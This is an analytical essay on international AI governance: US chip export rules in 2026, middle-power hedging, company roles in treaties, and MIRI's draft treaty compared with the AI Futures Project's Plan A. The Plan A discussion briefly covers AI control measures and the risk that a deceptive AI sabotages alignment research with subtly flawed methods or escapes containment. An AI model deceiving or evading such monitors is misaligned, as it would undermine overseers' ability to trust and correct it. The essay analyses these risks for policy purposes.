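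Less than six months later, the terms changed again. In an announcement dated 15 November, BIS (2026) said a new rule would stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The announcement names no countries, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It dates the filing to 16 November and says the rule took effect on publication. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the agency published the rule on 19 November and formally rescinded the 2025 framework.

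Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five. Officials will decide case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), considering American security, the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Suppliers need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and monthly reports identify the parties, the chips and their destination.

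Another part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if their owner starts serving such customers. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

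The United States had a serious reason to act. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The rule is also not a ban, and a country can improve its chances of getting licences by tightening its own controls.

Even so, it treats foreign and American companies in the same country differently. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. If licences are slow or uncertain, American companies will probably own more of the compute in Malaysia. Malaysia would still earn money from land, construction and electricity, but its government would have less control over the machines.

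Cooperation with Washington has not guaranteed stable terms. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025) reported taking part in the December 2025 summit that agreed the Pax Silica declaration, and eleven months later the United States put Singapore on the list of five countries. BIS eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires licences for the UAE too, except for deals involving only certain preapproved entities. The commerce secretary can add more countries without their consent after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that the rule mentions import restrictions and trade blacklisting as possible responses to states that tolerate evasion.

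So far the affected governments have mostly tried to keep their access to US chips. Singapore said it was exploring "trusted access" for its companies (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there used their chips, but added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls (Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told data centres to comply. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) includes no statement from Brazil's government on the rule, but mentions an earlier Brazilian offer to trade minerals for chips.

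These reactions fit hedging better than balancing. Singapore helps with inspections while keeping its own laws separate from Washington's. But the reactions came within days, and a state that wanted to balance would need years to find other suppliers. The governments may also think the rule is aimed at China rather than at them, in which case Walt would not expect them to resist.

China is better able to respond with threats. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Smaller countries could be hurt by both powers' controls without having a say in either.

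### A middle power's choice

Suppose a middle power can join the leader, join a rival bloc, wait, or accept the leader's offer while keeping some alternatives, such as a domestic AI programme and contracts with the rival's companies. The benefits come in two periods. In the first, the leader still needs the country's minerals and data-centre sites. In the second, AI is more valuable, but the leader needs the country less and may break its promises. The numbers are invented.

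| Choice | First period | Second period, promise kept | Second period, promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the leader fully | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Join the leader and hedge | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Join the rival bloc | 6 | 14 | −6 |
| Wait | 4 | 11 | 11 |

A country that fully joins the leader closes its own programme and ends its ties with the rival, so it is badly off if the leader abandons it. The value of the leader's offer therefore depends on how likely the leader is to break its word. Waiting brings a country less now but doesn't require it to rely on anyone's promise. If the middle power thinks the rival bloc has a 30% chance of breaking its promises, joining that bloc is worth 14 units on average, slightly less than the 15 from waiting.

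| Chance that the leader breaks its promise | Join fully | Join and hedge | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 24.4 | 15 |
| 30% | 21 | 21.2 | 15 |
| 50% | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 70% | 9 | 14.8 | 15 |

With complete trust, joining fully would be worth 30 units, twice as much as waiting. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of abandonment lowers that value by 3 units, so waiting is better once the chance passes 50%. Hedging is better than full membership above about 29%, and better than waiting up to about 69%. A leader that demands exclusive loyalty can therefore lose partners who would have joined on looser terms. The example uses averages, and a cautious state would give the worst outcome more weight and start hedging at a lower chance of abandonment.

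The leader could instead make waiting less attractive. Suppose it threatened to withdraw the offer, so that a country that waited expected only 5 units in the second period. Waiting would then be worth 9 in total, and full membership would be better as long as the chance of abandonment was below 70%. Sanctions would have a similar effect. But a government that signs under threat has seen the leader use its power to coerce, and may then think abandonment more likely.

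### What could make the promise safer

Suppose the middle power puts the chance of abandonment at 60%. Joining fully is then worth 12 units, less than waiting. The leader could make abandonment less damaging by placing chips and copies of the permitted models in the country, with local control over whether they run, or by depositing money with a neutral body that would pay out if the leader broke the agreement. If this raised the worst outcome from −10 to 0, joining would be worth 18 units. A deposit would also give the leader a reason to keep its word, without the danger of handing over models it could not take back.

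Providing benefits earlier also makes joining more attractive. If the leader moved 5 units of benefits from the second period to the first, joining would be worth 15, the same as waiting. An honest leader would lose little by doing this, but it would bear more of the risk that the partner took the early benefits and left.

The leader could also make its terms harder to change. BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the 60-day comment period ended. A treaty or an act of Congress would take longer to undo, and a required notice period would give members time to restart their own programmes. Seats and votes on the governing body could help, but only if the leader could not act outside it.

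Members could protect each other with a clause that freed them all from their limits on building AI if the leader cut off any one of them without following an agreed procedure. Suppose the leader would gain 5 units by cutting off one of ten members but lose 2 units for each member that left. If all ten left, it would lose 20 units. Using the clause would be dangerous because it could restart the race that the settlement was meant to stop. The clause would also deter the leader only while the leader still needed something from the members.

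## AI companies as parties

Governments would sign an AI settlement, but company employees would have to carry out most of it, for example by stopping a training run, letting inspectors into a data centre or giving another country access to a model. Private companies cannot sign a treaty, although they own the leading models and most of the chips used to train and run them.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states. A 1986 convention extends similar rules to international organisations such as the UN. It has not entered into force, but governments accept that organisations can make treaties within the powers their members gave them.

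Companies, unlike states, cannot make treaties. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's 1933 contract with Iran was also a treaty between the two governments. In 1952 the Court ruled that the agreement was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and found that it had no jurisdiction over the case.

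States can still involve companies in other ways, and a company can have more than one of these roles at once.

| Company's role | What it signs | Who can act if it breaks the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of its home state's law | Nothing | Its own government | Chemical manufacturers |
| Contractor | A contract alongside the treaty | The other party to the contract, as well as its government | Seabed mining companies |
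| Holder of a seat or vote | Sometimes an operating agreement | The organisation's members | COMSAT in Intelsat |
| Equal negotiator | The main agreement | Anyone strong enough | The English East India Company |

### Laws at home and contracts abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, binds companies only through their governments. Each member must apply the treaty's prohibitions to everyone on its territory and let international inspectors into commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Manufacturers helped design inspection rules that would protect trade secrets, but they had no vote on the rules.

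An AI treaty would need similar national laws, and current laws have gaps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that the US and Chinese governments cannot notify each other of serious AI incidents until each requires its own companies to report them. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, according to an interview in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A company that kept a powerful model for internal use might therefore not be covered.

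A parallel contract would let an international body act against a company directly. The company might agree to admit inspectors, accept arbitration and deposit money that it would lose if it cheated. The deposit would have to be large if inspectors were likely to miss a violation. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from a secret training run, keeps the gain even if inspectors find out, and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The deposit would have to exceed $50 billion for the company to expect a loss from cheating. If inspectors caught half of all violations, just over $20 billion would be enough.

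Seabed mining combines both methods. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a private company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The sponsor has to take reasonable steps to make the company comply, and the company can take contract disputes to a special chamber of the Convention's tribunal.

In 1982 the negotiators tried to bring in four private consortia that had already begun exploring. They offered priority at chosen sites to consortia that had spent at least $30 million, but none of the four registered. The United States licensed them under its own law instead. The first investors to register, in 1987, had the backing of India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union.

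The Metals Company, based in Canada, held seabed exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. In 2025, President Trump ordered faster licensing of seabed mining by the United States, which is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Within a week, the company's American subsidiary applied for a licence. Contracts and sponsors do little to restrain a company when a powerful state outside the treaty offers it another route. An AI company might likewise look for a host state outside the settlement, so limits on chips would have to apply wherever it built.

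### A private company with a veto

The best precedent for giving a company votes is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The idea came from the American government. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build an international satellite system itself. AT&T traditionally negotiated directly with foreign governments, but officials wanted the government to oversee the diplomacy. They wanted the system to also serve developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

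Congress responded in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public mandate. Telephone and telegraph carriers could hold half of its shares and the public the other half. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the law required him to supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments.

Another reason for the partnership, according to a US Senate report, was that individual companies would not take on the risks of a global system. This is compatible with AT&T's plan if AT&T meant to serve only the profitable routes between rich countries.

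Two agreements set up a global commercial communications satellite system in 1964. Governments signed the main one, and each then either signed the second itself or named a communications body, "public or private", to do so. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) contains both texts. The United States named COMSAT, Britain named its Postmaster General and Japan named a telecommunications company, while the French government signed the second agreement itself.

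These signatories paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and voted in proportion to their shares. COMSAT had 61% and Britain, in second place, had 8.4%. COMSAT therefore owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost. It also managed the system, supervised by a committee of signatories.

COMSAT had enough votes to win an ordinary decision alone, though other members had to attend for the meeting to count. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and COMSAT's fee as manager, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, COMSAT, held. No group could reach that total without COMSAT, so a company with private shareholders held a veto over the most important decisions. But COMSAT also needed foreign partners, such as Britain and France together. For some urgent decisions, the margin fell after 60 days to 8.5, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia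 and Japan, so European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

COMSAT could not use this position independently of its government. If a government withdrew from the main agreement, its signatory automatically lost its place. In turn, the main agreement did not take effect for a government until its signatory had signed the second agreement.

Intelsat's members also required contractors to disclose inventions that came from its work, and other signatories could use those inventions in the satellite system without paying royalties. An AI company would probably resist such a rule, since a training method developed for a joint project could also improve its competitors' models.

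The 1964 terms were temporary. Forethought explains that both sides expected European technology to catch up, so the United States accepted less influence later in return for control over the first satellites.

The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its text, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), separates political decisions from commercial ones:

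- Governments met in an assembly with one vote each, which set general policy and decided on changes to the treaty.
- Signatories met separately, also with one vote each, and set general rules on charges and access to the satellites.
- A board of governors ran the business, with votes that depended on how much each signatory used the satellites. Nobody could cast more than 40% of them.

COMSAT could no longer block a board decision alone, because any decision backed by all but three of the governors passed, whatever their shares. It also lost management of the system, though the transition lasted until 1979. Competition from cables and regional satellites later weakened Intelsat, and its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

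The arrangement worked partly because Congress had created COMSAT for this purpose. The American government also paid for much of the early research and controlled the rockets. Today's AI companies existed before any settlement, raised their own money and control most of their own chips. A government could still create an AI equivalent of COMSAT, but it would have to persuade or force existing companies to transfer assets to the new company.

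### What MacAskill keeps and changes

In a Forethought proposal, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint AI project he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Like Intelsat, it would have a small group of founders and interim terms, but companies would have less power. They could buy shares but could not vote or sit on the board, whereas the American company COMSAT could cast its country's votes in Intelsat.

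MacAskill hopes that selling shares to AI companies would raise capital and make the plan more acceptable to business, and that keeping them off the board would make it more acceptable to governments. His draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, but lets other companies and individuals buy shares.

AI developers would mostly be contractors. The project might hire Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models. A member would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept checks that the resulting system could not do much AI research on its own.

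The choice of developer would count as one of the project's most important decisions, so the United States could not make it alone. But a contractor can be powerful without a vote, because its staff would know the model better than anyone checking their work, and replacing them partway through development could delay the project by months. Intelsat's members needed about six years after the permanent agreement took effect to finish taking management away from COMSAT, and satellites were much easier to inspect than AI models.

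### Seats for an industry

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives seats to representatives of an industry instead of individual companies. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so an employer delegate can oppose their own government. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, where these exist.

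A labour convention needs a two-thirds majority at the conference and binds only states that later ratify it. Employers, who hold a quarter of the votes, help write the rules but cannot block a convention that everyone else supports or bind governments to one.

A minority that holds seats in an organisation can disrupt its work. In 2012 employers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) objected to the view of ILO experts that the convention on freedom of association protects a right to strike. Because of the dispute, the committee that reviews how countries apply labour conventions could not agree on which cases to examine, and it examined none that year. In 2023 the ILO asked the International Court of Justice to settle whether the convention protects that right.

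The ILO has also struggled over who counts as a genuine representative. The United States withdrew from 1977 to 1980, partly because it thought that employer and worker delegates from communist countries spoke for their governments. An AI body would probably have the same argument about Chinese developers. China could reply that American developers depend on military contracts and export licences, so their independence is doubtful too.

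Under a labour-style structure, states would also have to decide who sits opposite the companies. Giving seats to developers alone would leave out their staff, the businesses that use their models and people whose jobs are at risk.

### What companies did in 2026

AI executives had unusual access to diplomacy in September 2026 but no formal power. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council as witnesses without a vote.

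Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted governments that are accountable to their people to help make them. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). All of these proposals would bind companies through governments or shared standards without requiring that any company be given a seat.

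The governments disagreed about what should follow. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, while the United States again opposed a global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News also reported that Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended a White House dinner with Trump and Xi the next day. Such access may let executives influence a deal without the duties of a formal role.

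On 29 September, AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It was voluntary, so foreign governments could not enforce it.

Earlier that month, Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for companies to pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would follow training as it happened and check whether a model had reached agreed danger thresholds. The Indian Express notes that American law does not require this and that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role of this kind. Some of the pressure came from Anthropic researchers, who warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

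Amodei also promised the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Anthropic would decide for itself how much was necessary, and a competitor might judge differently. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that governments should not accept companies' claim to be trapped in a race. In his view, the race results from choices, including the companies' own, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported. Both views can be partly right. One company may gain little from slowing down alone, but companies that call the race dangerous can still support laws that would slow all of them.

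Chinese commentators suspected that the pacing proposals were meant to protect American companies. China Daily compared the coordination to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The newspaper added that a safety framework without China would not be global. Another state newspaper, Global Times, called Anthropic's proposal part of a "Cold War playbook".

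The charge is weak if American companies only slow themselves down, because that would help Chinese companies catch up. It is stronger if the same companies also write standards for everyone else or support tighter chip controls. China Daily's objection to the guest list is fair in either case, since Chinese developers did not help draft rules that might later apply to them.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. AI companies' development plans will affect whether such guardrails are practical. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which could conflict with any limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

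### Should companies have seats?

Negotiators need information that companies have, such as how long a training run takes, what an unreleased model can do and which inspection methods would expose trade secrets. But a witness or an embedded evaluator can supply this information without having a vote. Companies with seats at the negotiations would also have reason to present it in whatever way suited them.

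A government can seize an AI company's data centres, but it cannot make the company's researchers do good work there. MacAskill expects some of the best American researchers to be reluctant to join a government project, but thinks they might be more willing to join an international one. A company's cooperation is therefore valuable, though this may be a reason to pay for it rather than to give the company a vote.

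Companies could also obstruct a deal by hiding work, moving it abroad or lobbying a legislature to reject the treaty. Suppose a limit on training is worth 30 units to a country, but its leading AI company would lose 10. If the company could defeat the limit, the government might offer it a little over 10 units to comply and still gain nearly 20. If the company held a veto in the treaty body, it could ask for almost 30. A company seeking compensation would exaggerate its losses, but independent auditors could check at least some of them.

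The main argument against giving companies seats in the negotiations is that they have no mandate from the people a settlement would affect. Their directors answer to shareholders, who might gain from a risk that everyone shares. Governments also have conflicts of interest, and many are not democratic, but they at least have recognised authority to make binding commitments for their territories.

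Seats could also weaken a state's control over its own companies. A company with rights under a treaty might use them against a new safety law. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris used an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong to challenge an Australian public health law requiring plain cigarette packets. Australia spent years defending the law before Philip Morris lost in 2015. The arbitrators ruled against the company because they found that it had restructured its business to gain the treaty's protection.

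Votes for companies would further favour the United States, where the owners of most of the world's AI compute are headquartered. If five American companies and one Chinese company each held a seat, China would probably regard the American companies as extra American votes. An Intelsat-style rule that a company casts its country's votes would avoid this double counting, and would also make the company an agent of its government.

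Letting companies negotiate as equals would be the most dangerous option. The English East India Company had its own army and made treaties with Indian rulers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. Parliament began to tighten control of the company in 1773, but the British government did not take over its rule in India until 1858. The company had a royal charter throughout, so legal dependence on a state did not ensure effective control.

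For most purposes, binding AI companies through national law and a direct contract seems better than giving them a vote. The contract would let inspectors act without waiting for a company's government, and the company could lose its deposit even if that government protected it. A non-voting seat could let companies give technical advice. They would have a stronger case for a vote on narrow operational matters, such as testing methods or the protection of trade secrets. Intelsat's signatories could similarly handle operational matters without deciding what the organisation was for.

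## Proposals for a United States–China agreement

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the two governments could limit most frontier development through their own laws if they agreed to. Two groups have described in detail what such an agreement might contain. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a fictional history of the years to 2040 in which the American government makes good decisions about AI. The group calls it a recommendation,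 not a prediction.

MIRI's proposal and Plan A are both meant to delay superintelligence. MIRI's proposal would halt progress in general AI, while Plan A would slow it and share the results widely.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Governments' steps by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Large training runs, and research that would make AI more capable | AI above a ceiling that both countries raise together | None |
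| Checks | Inspectors wherever more than 16 H100-equivalents are connected | Audits of nearly all AI chips, and public research | None |
| Decisions | The United States and China by consensus | Bargaining between governments | Each government alone |
| Gains | Members keep existing AI and safe applications | Very fast growth, with AI access and income for other countries | Nothing to divide |
| End | When superintelligence looks safe, perhaps after decades | Superintelligence in about 2040 | Either side can stop talking |

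### Stopping or slowing

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the first limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the limit. People could keep using these models under the agreement.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could stop a project in France or India. Smaller runs would need no permission. An international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

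The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They raise the same problem with proposals to apply limits only later. For example, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would affect development only when models came close to posing a global threat. Both countries would give up much less under such a treaty, and it would be easier to sign. But the treaty would work only if tests gave enough warning, and a dangerous model would already exist by the time it failed a test.

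Plan A is more permissive. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The fullest summary is *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to the scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, after the American government sees several alarming new models and concludes that it has no control over the race. Existing companies continue to train models in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people.

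They then put millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

The MIRI researchers regard handing alignment research to AI as an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trying to. Plan A argues that the systems need not be trustworthy at first, because guards and limited data connections would keep them inside their data centres. Copying a system out over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people.

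Such precautions could stop an escape, but they would not guarantee good research. A deceptive system could propose an alignment method with a subtle flaw that people might miss. The plan therefore includes an early stage in which researchers try to make the systems more honest, using whatever reliable work they can get from them. The most important technical disagreement between the two proposals is probably whether this can work. Kokotajlo is less committed to his side than the title suggests. The scenario also sketches a "Plan S", a much longer halt, and in the discussion of the announcement he agreed that it might be better than Plan A.

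### Banning research or publishing it

Limits on training would gradually stop working if training methods kept improving. The MIRI researchers cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could connect without inspection, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

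MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement calls limits on large training runs a solid start, but not enough. Members would also ban research into more efficient training of general AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

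To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A ban on large projects therefore looks enforceable. They admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

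Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes this as the strangest and most important part of the plan. A company that cannot keep a breakthrough to itself has less reason to race for one. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

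One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might produce a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He preferred to confine advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Kokotajlo worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

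Plan A also includes measures to slow the improvement of algorithms, so the two proposals differ less than they first seem to. A dangerous discovery seems less likely under MIRI's research ban, but if someone made one, the rest of the world might learn of it late. Under Plan A, everyone would learn of it quickly, including people who wanted to misuse it.

### Finding the chips

Members of MIRI's agreement would have 120 days to declare every connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep their data centres, but inspectors would check how they used the chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join as a state, might accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for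 its nuclear facilities.

The drafters expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find. Yet by their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. Satellites and electricity records would not be enough, so enforcing the limit would also depend on sales records, informants and each government's willingness to search its own territory. A single illegal run of that size would not produce superintelligence, since many existing models were trained with more compute, but a country could use a series of such runs to develop better methods.

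In Plan A, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that each can audit. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be about 30,000. Plan A calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems build better AI systems, and this is one reason the plan ends in 2040.

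*Additional research for Plan A* is more cautious about these figures, reporting that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The estimate matters more for Plan A than for most treaties, because a hidden project that took five years instead of ten could overtake the legal ones while they waited below the ceiling.

The two proposals also differ on when monitoring could begin. Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary technology to take one or two years. The MIRI researchers think chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away and would use on-site inspectors until then.

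MIRI's draft would prohibit anyone from transferring chipmaking equipment, even within one country, unless the United States and China both consented. The United States could continue to keep advanced machines from Chinese factories, now with China's agreement, and China could refuse to let the American government equip a new plant in Arizona. China would probably object more strongly, because the rule would make it harder for China to catch up in the part of the industry where it is furthest behind.

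### Who settles disputes

The Executive Council in MIRI's draft could act only if the United States and China, its first members, both agreed. If they disagreed, the existing limits would remain in force. This favours caution at first, but less so over time, because improving methods make it easier to build a dangerous model within the same limits. The limits must therefore fall, and either country could veto a reduction. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

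Plan A has no such procedure, which is the main complaint in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). The post quotes an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a promising way, in 2031, to make AI that learns while in use. American regulators want to ban the method because they test models before approving them, and a model that kept learning could acquire abilities after the test. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban in both countries.

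The critic thinks an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight about. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, accepted a dispute procedure so that the stronger country would not simply get its way, whereas in Plan A the outcome still depends on "bargaining clout".

Plan A includes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, in which the United States and China place or build their data centres so that each can destroy the other's compute if the deal collapses, but would lose its own as well. According to the interview *Buying Into the Singularity*, some American data centres end up in Mongolia. This arrangement would require both governments to make themselves vulnerable on purpose, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage each other's projects without permission.

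The critic doubts that either country would sign. Radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to tell them whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government could also use its power for some unrelated purpose. For example, suppose the American economy produces 100 units, half of which depend on AI, and China's produces 80, a quarter of which depend on AI. If both lost their compute, the United States would produce 50 units and China 60. China would be poorer than before but ahead of the United States, which might appeal to a government that cared mostly about relative power.

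Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. He invited critics to propose a better institution, and argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of rules was a reason to refuse. This objection seems valid, if limited, since the US and Chinese governments would both ask what would happen between a disagreement and the destruction of a data centre.

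MIRI's draft contains a partial solution. Developers could use only training methods on a list kept by its technical body, and either country could veto additions to the list. If Plan A had a similar rule, the Chinese company in the 2031 episode would have to wait while the governments argued, and nobody would need to make threats. But the more cautious government would then control the pace for everyone, which could become intolerable if it used its veto to hold back a competitor rather than to prevent an accident.

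### Why China might refuse

Plan A argues that China would want a deal because it would be losing. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in AI capabilities and compute in 2029, and an enforced tie is better for China than defeat.

The critic is not convinced that China will be losing, or will think it is. He puts the American lead in models at about eight months. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, drones, electricity and much else that a country would need to turn AI into military or economic power. Chinese leaders would have to believe that a gap of months could be fatal before accepting one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not see the danger. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

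Forethought's race model gives a rough idea of how China's doubts would affect the terms. If China had a 20% chance of winning and expected to keep almost nothing after a defeat, it would accept as little as 6 units out of 10,000. If it instead expected the loser to keep 1,000 units and the winner to get 9,000, it would demand about 1,550, roughly 250 times as much. A bargain would still be possible, because on the same assumptions the United States would accept about 5,800, but the model leaves out what China would lose by letting American auditors into its data centres.

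MIRI's draft depends on a different belief, that avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the losses from stopping. It offers neither country any compensation except the assurance that the other has stopped too. MIRI admits that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that AI companies and financial markets would suffer. It also acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

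### Wealth and surveillance

Economic growth would be a stronger selling point for Plan A. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox describe a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. In the scenario, governments auction permits for scarce computing and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The dividend grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a large fall in prices. These numbers depend on assumptions about automation that many economists would dispute.

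The two powers would also have to keep their growth rates close. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase ninefold within ten years. Plan A proposes confining the fastest growth to special economic zones that all members monitor.

Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and some of the income, but hardly any votes. Astral Codex Ten describes their inclusion as a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary. Weaker states might reasonably worry, because their share would depend on the generosity of two governments that do not need them.

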